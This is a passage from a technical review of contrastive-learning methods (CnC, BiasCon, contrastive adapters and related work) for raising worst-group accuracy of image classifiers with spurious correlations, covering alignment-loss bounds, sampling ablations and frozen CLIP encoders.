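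Images can also be hard to learn for other reasons, most obviously because their class labels are wrong. *Sebra* found that mislabelled images tended to come last in the ranking, where they serve as positives for the rest of their class. CnC has a similar weakness. If a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", the first network will probably predict "landbird", and CnC will then treat the image as a waterbird on land. If 1% of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land were mislabelled, there would be about 35 such images in addition to the 56 real waterbirds on land.

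## Why should bringing groups of one class together raise worst-group accuracy?

The final layer of a classifier receives only the embedding. If cows on grass and cows on sand have identical embeddings, the final layer gives them identical scores, so the classifier can't do well on one group and badly on the other. CnC and *SpurCon* both rely on this argument. Zhang and colleagues extend it to groups whose embeddings are close but not identical.

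### The alignment loss and the bound

Let $G$ and $G'$ be the images of two groups in one class, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The *alignment loss* is the average distance between an image from one group and an image from the other:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(G,G')=\frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the encoder's output before normalisation. If a class $y$ has more than two groups, its alignment loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value over all pairs of those groups.

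Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every class $y$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\;B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)\;+\;\max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)$ is the expected loss on new images from the worst group in the class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)$ is the expected loss on the class as a whole.
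- $B$ is an upper limit on how much the final layer's weights can stretch the distance between two embeddings.
- $C_1$ is the most that the loss can change when the scores move by one unit. For cross-entropy it is $\sqrt{2}$.
- $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. Cross-entropy has no largest value unless the scores stay within limits, so the theorem has to assume one.
- $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $|\mathcal{G}_y|$ is the number of groups in the class.

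The proof has four steps.

1. If two embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, their scores differ by at most $Bd$, and their losses for the same class differ by at most $BC_1d$.
2. Pairing every image in one group with every image in the other shows that the groups' average training losses differ by at most $BC_1$ times the alignment loss.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. It extends the result from the training images to new ones and adds the term with the square root.
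4. The gap between the worst group and the class average is a weighted average of the differences between the worst group and each group in the class. It therefore can't exceed the largest of those differences.

### How loose is it?

Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the waterbird class has two groups, so the sample-size term for this group at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{8\log(40)/56}\approx 0.73$ times the maximum loss $C_2$. The term would be 0.17 times $C_2$ with 1,000 images, and it is 0.15 times $C_2$ for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA.

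Waterbirds on land make up 5% of their class and count towards its average, so the gap for that group can never exceed $0.95\,C_2$. Even perfect alignment therefore rules out only gaps between 0.73 and 0.95 times the maximum loss, $C_2$. If the classifier never gives the correct class a probability below 1%, $C_2$ is 4.6 and the sample-size term is 3.3, almost five times the loss from a fifty-fifty guess.

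The bound is loose partly because its constants are larger than necessary. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality would give about 0.24 instead of 0.73. More seriously, the inequality assumes that the network is chosen independently of the images, but training fits the network to those same images. For instance, the ERM classifier of Sagawa and colleagues fitted even the rare groups in training but often misclassified new images from them.

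A low alignment loss on training images can be misleading. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, the loss can be zero on the training images even though the embeddings of new images still reveal the subclass. The proof does apply to images not used in training, and Zhang and colleagues measure the alignment loss on test images.

The theorem gives a reason to expect that reducing the alignment loss will help, if $B$ stays about the same. It can't be used to predict worst-group accuracy, and it doesn't prove that training with CnC reduces the alignment loss, a question Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. They also point out that calculating the alignment loss requires group labels, which CnC is meant to do without.

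### Bad classifiers that satisfy the bound

A classifier that gets 40% of cows wrong on grass and 40% wrong on sand may have no gap between the two groups, but its worst-group accuracy is still poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a corollary that bounds the worst-group loss itself by the average loss divided by the share of the smallest class, plus an alignment term and a sample-size term like those in the theorem. Waterbirds are about 23% of their training set, so the bound multiplies the average loss by about 4.3. A method therefore has to keep the average loss low as well as align the groups, which is a reason to include cross-entropy.

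An encoder that gives every image the same embedding also has an alignment loss of zero, although its classifier must predict the same class for every image. The negatives in CnC's loss penalise this. With one positive and no negatives, the contrastive loss of such an encoder would be zero. Adding one negative raises it to $\log 2\approx 0.69$, and the loss then falls towards zero as the negative moves away from the anchor. Cross-entropy also helps to separate the classes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with the contrastive loss alone and fitted the final layer afterwards, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.0%, compared with 88.5% when they trained with both losses jointly.

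Whether the groups share a class also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried DANN, an adversarial method that makes the embeddings of two sets of images hard to tell apart, regardless of class. When they split the images by the inferred value of the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, lower than with ERM. Because background and class are correlated, matching the embeddings of all images with one background to those of all images with the other tends to mix the classes.

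Another gap in the argument is that the theorem uses raw distances, while CnC's contrastive loss uses normalised embeddings. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ with cosine similarity $s$,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert v\rVert)^2+2\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert(1-s).$$

The contrastive loss can increase $s$, but it doesn't directly control the embeddings' lengths. Two embeddings that point in the same direction with lengths 1 and 10 have a similarity of 1 but are still a distance of 9 apart. The alignment loss is also only comparable between networks with a similar $B$, because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Halving every embedding and doubling the final layer's weights halves the alignment loss but leaves the product $B\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}$ and all predictions unchanged.

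A high alignment loss isn't always harmful. Two groups with exactly the same distribution of embeddings still have a positive alignment loss if the images within each group differ from one another. FairKL, the term proposed by Barbano and colleagues, avoids this by comparing distances within a group with distances between groups. The groups may also differ only in a direction that the final layer ignores, and such a difference doesn't affect the predictions.

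### Measurements on Colored MNIST

Zhang and colleagues tested the connection on their five-colour version of Colored MNIST. They varied the share of training digits that had the colour associated with their class, coloured the test digits at random, and trained a small convolutional network at each setting. They measured the alignment loss and estimated the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, between the embedding and the class and between the embedding and the colour.

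As the correlation between colour and class grew stronger, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell, its alignment loss rose, and its embeddings contained more information about colour and less about the class. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the embeddings contained more information about colour than about the digit, even if they still contained a lot about the digit. With 99.5% of the training digits in their usual colour, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0.0% and its average accuracy was 20.1%, about what a classifier would get by looking only at colour.

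JTT and CnC kept worst-group accuracy high at correlations where ERM failed. CnC had the lowest alignment loss throughout and the highest worst-group accuracy when more than 99% of digits had their usual colour. JTT's embeddings contained slightly more information about the class than CnC's, but also much more about colour. When 99.9% of digits had their usual colour, only CnC's embeddings contained more information about the class than about colour.

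These results fit the theorem, but within the ERM runs, the strength of the correlation could affect both the alignment loss and the accuracy. Comparing methods at the same correlation gives better evidence, although the methods also differ in how often they train the network on the rare images. The information estimates are also rough. Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression to predict the class or colour from the embedding, then calculate the mutual information from its predicted probabilities. An overconfident regression would inflate the estimate, and a linear model would miss information that only a nonlinear one could extract.

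### Training on the alignment loss alone

A more direct test is to reduce the alignment loss and see whether accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues replaced CnC's contrastive loss with the alignment loss and kept everything else the same, including cross-entropy and the choice of positives. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The paper appears to have swapped the worst-group and average accuracies for the alignment-loss runs, because worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the average. The table puts them in the order that fits the paper's description.

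| Dataset and loss | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about class | Information about attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, alignment loss | 82.3 | 88.9 | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.327 |
| Waterbirds, contrastive loss | 88.5 | 90.9 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.002 |
| CelebA, alignment loss | 82.3 | 85.9 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| CelebA, contrastive loss | 88.8 | 89.9 | 0.300 | 0.244 | 0.145 |

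On Waterbirds, the alignment loss was about a third as large as CnC's, but worst-group accuracy was 6 points lower and the embeddings contained far more information about the background. This may be because training shrank all the distances, including those between classes, and left a small difference between backgrounds that a linear classifier could still detect. CnC's own alignment loss on Waterbirds was only 13% lower than SupCon's, yet its worst-group accuracy was 26 points higher.

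Training on the alignment loss did much better than ERM, but only about as well as JTT, which just repeats misclassified images. The improvement over ERM may therefore come largely from using the rare images more often. The further gain from CnC's contrastive loss supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that pushing apart pairs of images that share a spurious attribute also matters.

### BiasCon as an estimate of shared information

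Hong and Yang justify BiasCon with a different use of mutual information. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the embeddings of two images that have the same class but different attributes. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the information they share. For $N$ such pairs, the bound is

$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{h(z_{1i},z_{2i})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}h(z_{1i},z_{2j})}\right],\qquad h(u,v)=\exp(u\cdot v/\tau).$$

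Apart from a constant, the right-hand side has the form of BiasCon with its sign reversed, so reducing BiasCon raises the bound. Hong and Yang conclude that the encoder learns class features and discards attribute features. They interpret SoftCon, which weights pairs by their distance in the limited network, in the same way.

The bound explains why the encoder should keep the class, which the two images share, but not why it should discard the attribute, since keeping extra information never reduces the mutual information. With two attribute values, keeping the attribute even increases the mutual information. A cow on grass always has a cow on sand as its positive, so the ground in one image determines the ground in the other. If all four groups are equally common, an embedding that records only the class or only the attribute shares 1 bit with its partner, and an embedding that records both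 shares 2 bits. With ten equally common colours, the attribute adds only about 0.15 bits, because knowing one image's colour rules out only one colour for the other.

BiasCon penalises the attribute because its function $h$ is large only when two embeddings are similar. An attribute-only encoder places the cow on grass and the cow on sand at opposite points, so $h$ is small for every positive pair. A more flexible function could learn to be large for opposite grounds, which would remove the penalty. The match with InfoNCE is also only approximate, because the bound assumes that negatives come from the same distribution as positives. But in an ordinary batch, most images in BiasCon's denominator are bias-aligned, while the positives of a bias-aligned anchor are all bias-conflicting.

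### Theory since 2024

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues leaves out the separation between classes and counts differences that the final layer ignores. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that accounts for both. They assume two classes and two attribute values, with normally distributed embeddings that have the same covariance $\Sigma$ in every group. They also assume that changing the attribute shifts the average embedding equally in both classes, and that bias-conflicting images are almost absent from training. In the usual case, where the classifier relies on the attribute in the direction of the correlation, the worst-group error is

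$$E_{\text{wg}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\beta^{\top}\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}},\qquad c=\frac{\beta^{\top}\Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ contains the final layer's weights. $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the difference between the average embeddings of two groups in one class, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the corresponding difference between the two classes when the attribute is fixed. The denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's score within a group. So $s$ is how many standard deviations the attribute shifts the score, and $c$ is how many the class shifts it.

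For example, if $c=4$ and $s=2$, the error is 16% on the bias-conflicting groups and 0.1% on the others. If training reduces $s$ to zero and leaves $c$ unchanged, every group has an error of 2.3%. When 95% of images are bias-aligned, this raises the average error from 0.9% to 2.3%, so average accuracy can fall even though worst-group accuracy improves. If training pulled all embeddings together until the class no longer affected the score, $c$ would be zero and the worst-group error would be at least 50%.

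Their method, SCER, adds a penalty on $s$ and a reward for $c$ to group DRO. It uses group labels and compares average embeddings instead of pairs of images. On a version of Colored MNIST with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with group DRO, 71.6% with either addition alone and 72.8% with both. When one group was missing from training, which is closer to the theorem's assumptions, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.1% to 59.6%. These results support reducing group differences while preserving class differences, but they don't test a pairwise loss.

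*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) analyses contrastive learning without class labels. It assumes that common alterations make images cluster mainly by the spurious feature. Under this assumption, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings can rely on that feature even if the encoder was trained on groups of equal size. Equal group sizes may therefore not prevent this reliance when no positive pair joins two groups of one class.

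*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) studies classes whose average embeddings move between training and later use. Its bound on the resulting increase in loss is proportional to both the size of the movement and the maximum length of the embeddings. The paper concerns changes between datasets in general, not spurious attributes, but its bound likewise depends on embedding length, which a loss on normalised vectors doesn't control.

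## How does the sampling of pairs change the result?

Zhang and colleagues tested CnC's rule for choosing pairs by relaxing parts of it while keeping the loss the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent. "Prediction" means the prediction recorded from CnC's first network.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class (SupCon) | Different class | 62.3 / 96.8 | 61.5 / 90.4 |
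| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2 / 95.6 | 79.2 / 89.5 |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction, any class | 86.1 / 93.6 | 75.0 / 88.2 |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction, different class (CnC) | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |

With SupCon's pairs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was no higher than ERM's 62.6%. Restricting the positives to images with a different prediction added 19.9 points on Waterbirds and 17.7 on CelebA. Restricting the negatives as well added another 6.3 and 9.6 points. When the restrictions are added in this order, the one on positives accounts for about three quarters of the total gain on Waterbirds and two thirds on CelebA.

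The split between the effects of positives and negatives might look different if the negatives were changed first, but the ablation has no run that combines SupCon's positives with CnC's negatives. FSCL uses roughly that combination, and its choice of negatives produced most of its improvement over SupCon.

Negatives chosen only by prediction can come from the anchor's own class. If the predictions match the backgrounds, about 98% of the images that share a prediction with a landbird on land are also landbirds on land. The loss then mostly pushes apart images that share both class and background, as EnD does, and cross-entropy has to separate the classes. On Waterbirds, this rule's worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points lower than CnC's, but its average accuracy was 2.7 points higher. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 13.8 points lower than CnC's. It was also 4 points lower there than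 with negatives chosen only by class, but that difference could be due to chance because the rule's results had a spread of 5.9 points between runs.

### Alignment as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that CnC succeeds because it has a lower alignment loss. The next table shows this loss for the same runs. It also shows the embeddings' information about the class minus their information about the attribute, calculated from the paper's estimates.

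| Pairs | Waterbirds: alignment loss | Waterbirds: class minus attribute | CelebA: alignment loss | CelebA: class minus attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 0.693 | −0.125 | 0.383 | −0.093 |
| Negatives by class only | 0.622 | 0.199 | 0.345 | −0.004 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 0.667 | 0.334 | 0.337 | −0.005 |
| CnC | 0.602 | 0.354 | 0.300 | 0.099 |

SupCon has the highest alignment loss and the lowest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, and CnC has the lowest loss and the highest accuracy. But of the two partial rules, the one with the lower alignment loss also has the lower worst-group accuracy on both datasets. That rule is choosing negatives by class on Waterbirds and choosing them by prediction on CelebA.

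The CelebA reversal means little, because the two alignment losses differ by only 0.008 and one of them has a spread of 0.059 between runs. The Waterbirds reversal is harder to dismiss, because the difference is 0.045, more than three times the spread of either sampling rule. Choosing negatives by prediction also gave about the same alignment loss as SupCon, but worst-group accuracy was 24 points higher.

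A likely reason is that this rule pushes apart images within a group, which raises the alignment loss even if the groups don't differ on average. Accuracy can therefore improve a lot without a lower alignment loss.

The difference between class and attribute information does better, ranking all four rules correctly on both datasets, although the two partial rules practically tie on CelebA. But the relationship is loose. On Waterbirds, training on the alignment loss alone (a difference of −0.075) gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as choosing negatives by class (0.199). With so few runs, these figures only suggest that an encoder has to discard information about the attribute and keep information about the class, and that the alignment loss measures this imperfectly.

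### Batches without exceptions

CnC looks for suitable partners in the whole training set, so every anchor gets positives. BiasCon looks only within the current batch, where there may not be any. Hong and Yang used batches of 64 images on Biased MNIST, before making the altered copies. At a correlation of 99.5%, the probability that a random batch contains no bias-conflicting image is

$$0.995^{64}\approx 0.73.$$

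Even when a batch contains a digit in an unusual colour, that image is a positive only for the other images of the same digit, about six on average. A digit in its usual colour has at least one positive in only about 3% of random batches.

Hong and Yang therefore draw two batches at each step. The batch for cross-entropy is random, while the batch for BiasCon contains rare combinations more often. The probability of drawing image $i$ for the BiasCon batch is proportional to

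$$Q(i)\propto\min\left(\frac{1}{p(b_i\mid y_i)},\;\;\gamma\cdot\min_{y,b}\frac{1}{p(b\mid y)}\right),$$

where $p(b_i\mid y_i)$ is the share of images in class $y_i$ that have the attribute value $b_i$. The clip $\gamma$ limits how much more often the sampler can draw one image than another.

At 99.5% correlation, each of a digit's nine unusual colours makes up about 0.056% of its images. Without the clip, the sampler would draw a digit in an unusual colour about 1,800 times as often as one in its usual colour, and 90% of the batch would be bias-conflicting. With a clip of 10, the value that Hong and Yang used on Biased MNIST, it draws such a digit 10 times as often. The bias-conflicting share of the batch is then

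$$\frac{10\times0.005}{10\times0.005+0.995}\approx 0.048,$$

and the probability that a batch contains none falls to $0.952^{64}$, or about 4%. A digit in its usual colour now has a positive in about 26% of batches, so most anchors still have none.

On CelebA, Hong and Yang set the clip at 30 for blond hair and 50 for heavy makeup. The makeup training set has 163 photographs of men and 49,804 of women with heavy makeup. The sampler draws each of these photographs of men about 50 times as often as each of those of women, but repeating them doesn't add variety. This may partly explain BiasCon's small gain on that task.

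*SpurCon* requires even more specific pairs in its batches, because it gives the highest weight to pairs of images that share a class and an identifier, such as the patient, but differ in the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, where the identifier is the bird's species, the sampler tends to put images of one species in the same batch. On chest X-rays and skin lesions, it prioritizes including every group instead, because some groups are very small.

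### Does oversampling help?

Hong and Yang also trained BiasCon without the extra image alterations, and then without both the alterations and the oversampling. The table shows the unbiased accuracy (%) of the three versions on Biased MNIST. The second column gives the probability that a random batch of 64 contains no bias-conflicting image, and the third gives the same probability with a clip of 10.

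| Correlation | No exceptions, random | No exceptions, clip of 10 | Neither addition | Oversampling only | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% | 53% | 86.6 | 89.4 | 94.5 |
| 99.7% | 83% | 15% | 95.4 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 99.5% | 73% | 4% | 96.2 | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| 99% | 53% | 0.2% | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| 95% | 4% | under 0.1% | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| 90% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.9 |

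Oversampling alone raised accuracy by 2.8 points at the strongest correlation. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points at correlations of 99.7%, 99.5% and 99%, and made almost no difference at 95% and 90%.

Hong and Yang give two reasons for this pattern. The first is that batches already contain enough positive pairs when the correlation is weaker. This fits the results at 95% and 90% but not at 99.7%, where oversampling lowered accuracy even though 83% of random batches contain no exceptions. The second is that oversampling makes the network learn features that are useful only for the repeated images, which fits the results at intermediate correlations better.

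Batches without a bias-conflicting image may also do less harm than one would expect from their number, because the useful pairs in the other batches add up over training. With 60,000 training digits, an epoch has about 940 batches of 64. At 99.7% correlation, about 160 of these contain a bias-conflicting image, which comes to about 13,000 batches over the 80 epochs that Hong and Yang trained for.

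The extra alterations rotate the digits by up to 20 degrees and change their brightness, contrast and saturation. Adding them to oversampling raised accuracy at every correlation, by 5.1 points at 99.9% and by 0.5 points at 90%. Hong and Yang say the alterations help by making the repeated images more varied. The changes in brightness and saturation may also weaken the shortcut directly, because the shortcut in this dataset is a colour. The ablation doesn't include the alterations without oversampling, so it doesn't show whether oversampling still helps once the alterations are in place.

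SoftCon uses a clip of 50 on Biased MNIST. On nine-class ImageNet, Hong and Yang left out oversampling because they found it did not help, though they give no figures. Texture is probably a weaker shortcut on this dataset than colour is on Biased MNIST, since ordinary training lost only about one point of accuracy on the unbiased measure. Random batches may therefore contain enough same-class images with different textures.

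### What a CnC batch contains

CnC builds each batch around two anchors. If the first is the duck on a lake from the earlier Waterbirds example, the sampler collects four sets of images:

- 17 waterbirds that the first network classified correctly, including the duck
- 17 waterbirds with the prediction "landbird"
- 17 landbirds with the prediction "waterbird"
- 17 landbirds with the prediction "landbird"

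The second anchor is one of the misclassified waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues call this *two-sided* sampling.

If the predictions match the backgrounds, such a batch contains exactly 17 images from each of the four groups. Cross-entropy also covers the whole batch, so CnC trains its classifier on groups of equal size. Balancing the groups is a remedy in itself, and earlier researchers had proposed it without any contrastive loss, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. It also complicates the ablation at the start of this section, because the runs differ in their mix of images as well as in their pairs. Under SupCon's rule, only about 5% of the waterbirds in a batch would stand on land, compared with half under CnC's.

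An experiment with PGI, which has no contrastive loss, suggests that the mix of examples in each batch matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues first trained PGI on ordinary shuffled batches of Waterbirds. They tried several weights for its penalty on differing predictions, but worst-group accuracy was 51.0%, below ERM's. They then built the batches as they had for CnC. The 79.5% they report for PGI in their main comparison apparently comes from these runs. If so, the new batches added 28.5 points, and CnC's worst-group accuracy was only 9 points higher. The two methods infer their groups differently, so the contrastive loss may not account for all of those 9 points.

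The benefit of a second anchor is less certain. With only the original anchor, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.2% instead of 88.5%, but the spread over three runs was 3.6 points, compared with 0.3 points with two anchors. Two-sided sampling therefore seems to make training more consistent and may also improve accuracy. Applying the loss after a projection network lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.4%.

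There is little evidence on how many positives and negatives work best. Zhang and colleagues did not tune these numbers. They used as many as the sampling rule and the computer's memory allowed, which was 17 of each on Waterbirds, 32 on Colored MNIST and 64 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the procedure adds up the gradients from 32 batches before it changes the weights, so each update draws on 2,176 images but only 64 anchors.

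There is also little evidence on temperature. Zhang and colleagues tried only 0.05 and 0.1, and chose 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.05 for CelebA and Colored MNIST. Hong and Yang used 0.07 throughout. In principle, temperature should matter less for CnC than for SupCon. SupCon needs a low temperature to single out the few negatives that share the anchor's background, but CnC's sampler has already removed most of the negatives that don't.

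### Using the same few images many times

All these samplers repeatedly show the network the same few exceptions. In CnC's published algorithm, every correctly classified image starts a batch, so on Waterbirds each of the 56 waterbirds on land would appear about 1,400 times per epoch, or 7,000 times over the five training epochs. The actual number may be lower, because Zhang and colleagues also write that the number of misclassified images limits the length of training.

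*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* tests the effect of such repetition with an ordinary classifier. The experiment separately varies the pool of distinct bias-conflicting images (5% or 1% of the dataset) and the share of each batch of 256 drawn from that pool (half or about 1%). The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Pool | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
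|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8 | 47.0 |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2 | 33.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Drawing two images per batch from the large pool gave better results than drawing 128 from the small one, by 10.8 points on Colored MNIST and 3.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to overfitting. For example, if the small pool has no scribbled sevens in an unusual colour, the network can't learn from it that a scribbled seven is still a seven when the colour changes. Repeating the same exceptions still helped, as raising the small pool's share of the batch improved accuracy by 17.3 points on Colored MNIST and 9.1 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

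Sampling the same images repeatedly can harm a classifier if training goes on long enough. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and sampled each class equally often. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training. Giving the smaller class more weight in the loss had the same effect. They believe the networks overfitted to the blond men, whose photographs appeared far more often than in random batches. LaBonte and colleagues trained for about three times as many steps as is usual on CelebA, and well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

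Discarding images from the larger class until both classes were the same size avoided the repetition and worked better on CelebA. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy, because it also discarded about 70% of the landbirds on water, which were already rare. LaBonte and colleagues then combined the two methods, discarding some images from the larger class and oversampling the smaller class to make up the difference. This gave the best results on Waterbirds and reduced the collapse on CelebA, though discarding alone remained better there.

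Larger networks may be more prone to this kind of overfitting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that when training gives extra weight to small groups, larger models make more errors on the worst group. But LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, as long as the class-balancing method suited the dataset.

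None of these experiments used a contrastive loss, but CnC oversamples blond men far more than the class balancing that led to the collapse on CelebA. Balancing the classes raises their share of the batches from 0.9% to about 3%, while CnC would raise it to 25% if its predictions matched gender perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained CnC for only 15 epochs on CelebA and kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so a later collapse wouldn't appear in their results.

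## Can it be done on top of a frozen pretrained encoder?

CnC and BiasCon train the whole network. This is often impractical for a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP, because retraining one takes a lot of computing power and a company that sells access to one may supply only the embeddings. Many users therefore leave the encoder *frozen* (its weights never change) and train only a small component that takes the embeddings as input. A contrastive loss can train this component, but the component can use only information that the embeddings already contain.

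CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a bird, a user can embed one prompt per class, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", and choose the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This method, called *zero-shot classification*, needs no further training. Alternatively, the user can train a linear classifier on the image embeddings.

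### Contrastive adapters

In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) found that both approaches can fail badly on the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent, for two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with the larger ViT-L/14.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
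|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 / 93.5 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Adapter with cross-entropy | 60.8 / 96.0 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

On CelebA, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings had much lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification. Freezing the encoder therefore doesn't protect against a shortcut, because the final classifier can still learn it from the new training data.

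An *adapter* is a small network that turns one embedding $u$ into another of the same length:

$$f(u)=W_2^{\top}\,\sigma(W_1^{\top}u)$$

Here $W_1$ reduces the embedding to 128 numbers, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_2$ restores the original length. The adapted embedding then goes through zero-shot classification as before. For the ResNet-50, the adapter has about 263,000 weights, roughly 1% as many as the encoder.

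Zhang and Ré adapt CnC's idea to a frozen pretrained encoder. They first predict each image's class, using either zero-shot classification or clusters of the frozen embeddings. The anchors are images this prediction gets wrong, and the positives are images of the same class that it gets right. The negatives come from the anchor's nearest neighbours in other classes. Training alternates between a contrastive loss on these images and cross-entropy on batches in which wrongly and correctly predicted images are equally common.

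Resampling the batches doesn't explain the gain. With only resampling and cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 56.3% for the ResNet-50 and 75.1% for ViT-L/14, slightly lower than with the ordinary adapter. Adding the contrastive loss raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 17.9 points across five versions of CLIP. The contrastive loss alone gave unstable results, from 23.1% to 82.4%, probably because without cross-entropy nothing kept the adapted images close to the prompts for their classes.

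Choosing negatives from the nearest neighbours can't explain the gain on Waterbirds either. Zhang and Ré drew them from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so every image of the other class was eligible. The limit did restrict the choice on CelebA, which is far larger.

Contrastive adapters beat zero-shot classification by 8.5 to 56.0 points on all nine benchmarks that Zhang and Ré tried. But an ordinary adapter did better when the groups were subclasses of similar size instead of the result of a spurious correlation. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, the ordinary adapter reached 70.7%, compared with 62.0% for the contrastive adapter. Zhang and Ré had no group labels for the training images, but they used group labels on the validation images to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

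### Naming the attribute in words

Because CLIP also encodes text, a user can describe a shortcut instead of labelling it image by image. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) uses an object detector to list what appears in the training images, then measures how much CLIP's accuracy drops when each object is absent. Accuracy on "baby pacifier" dropped by more than 60 points when there was no baby in the picture. A person then decides whether the object is a shortcut or part of the class.

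They freeze both encoders but train the projection layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared space. The loss adds three terms to CLIP's own:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{image class}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text class}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{spurious}}$$

Each added term has a form similar to SupCon. The two class terms pull together images, or prompts, of the same class and push apart those of different classes. The spurious term does the same by attribute value instead of class. It can act either on images with attribute labels or on prompts that name the attribute, and with prompts no image needs an attribute label.

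The image version of the spurious term pushes waterbirds on water away from waterbirds on land, which are the pairs that CnC and BiasCon pull together. Only the class term pulls them together here. Combining the two terms may help the embedding represent class and background separately, but it doesn't train the embedding to discard the background.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, on Waterbirds (both in %). The larger encoder is a version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336×336-pixel images.

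| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| ERM | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |
| Added terms, attribute named in prompts | 77.5 / 84.7 | 89.7 / 97.1 |
| Added terms, attribute labels on images | 77.5 / 83.2 | 90.5 / 96.9 |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, which uses no information about the background, accounts for nearly all of the lead over ERM that Yang and colleagues emphasise (23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 32 for the larger encoder). The terms they added to that loss raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point.

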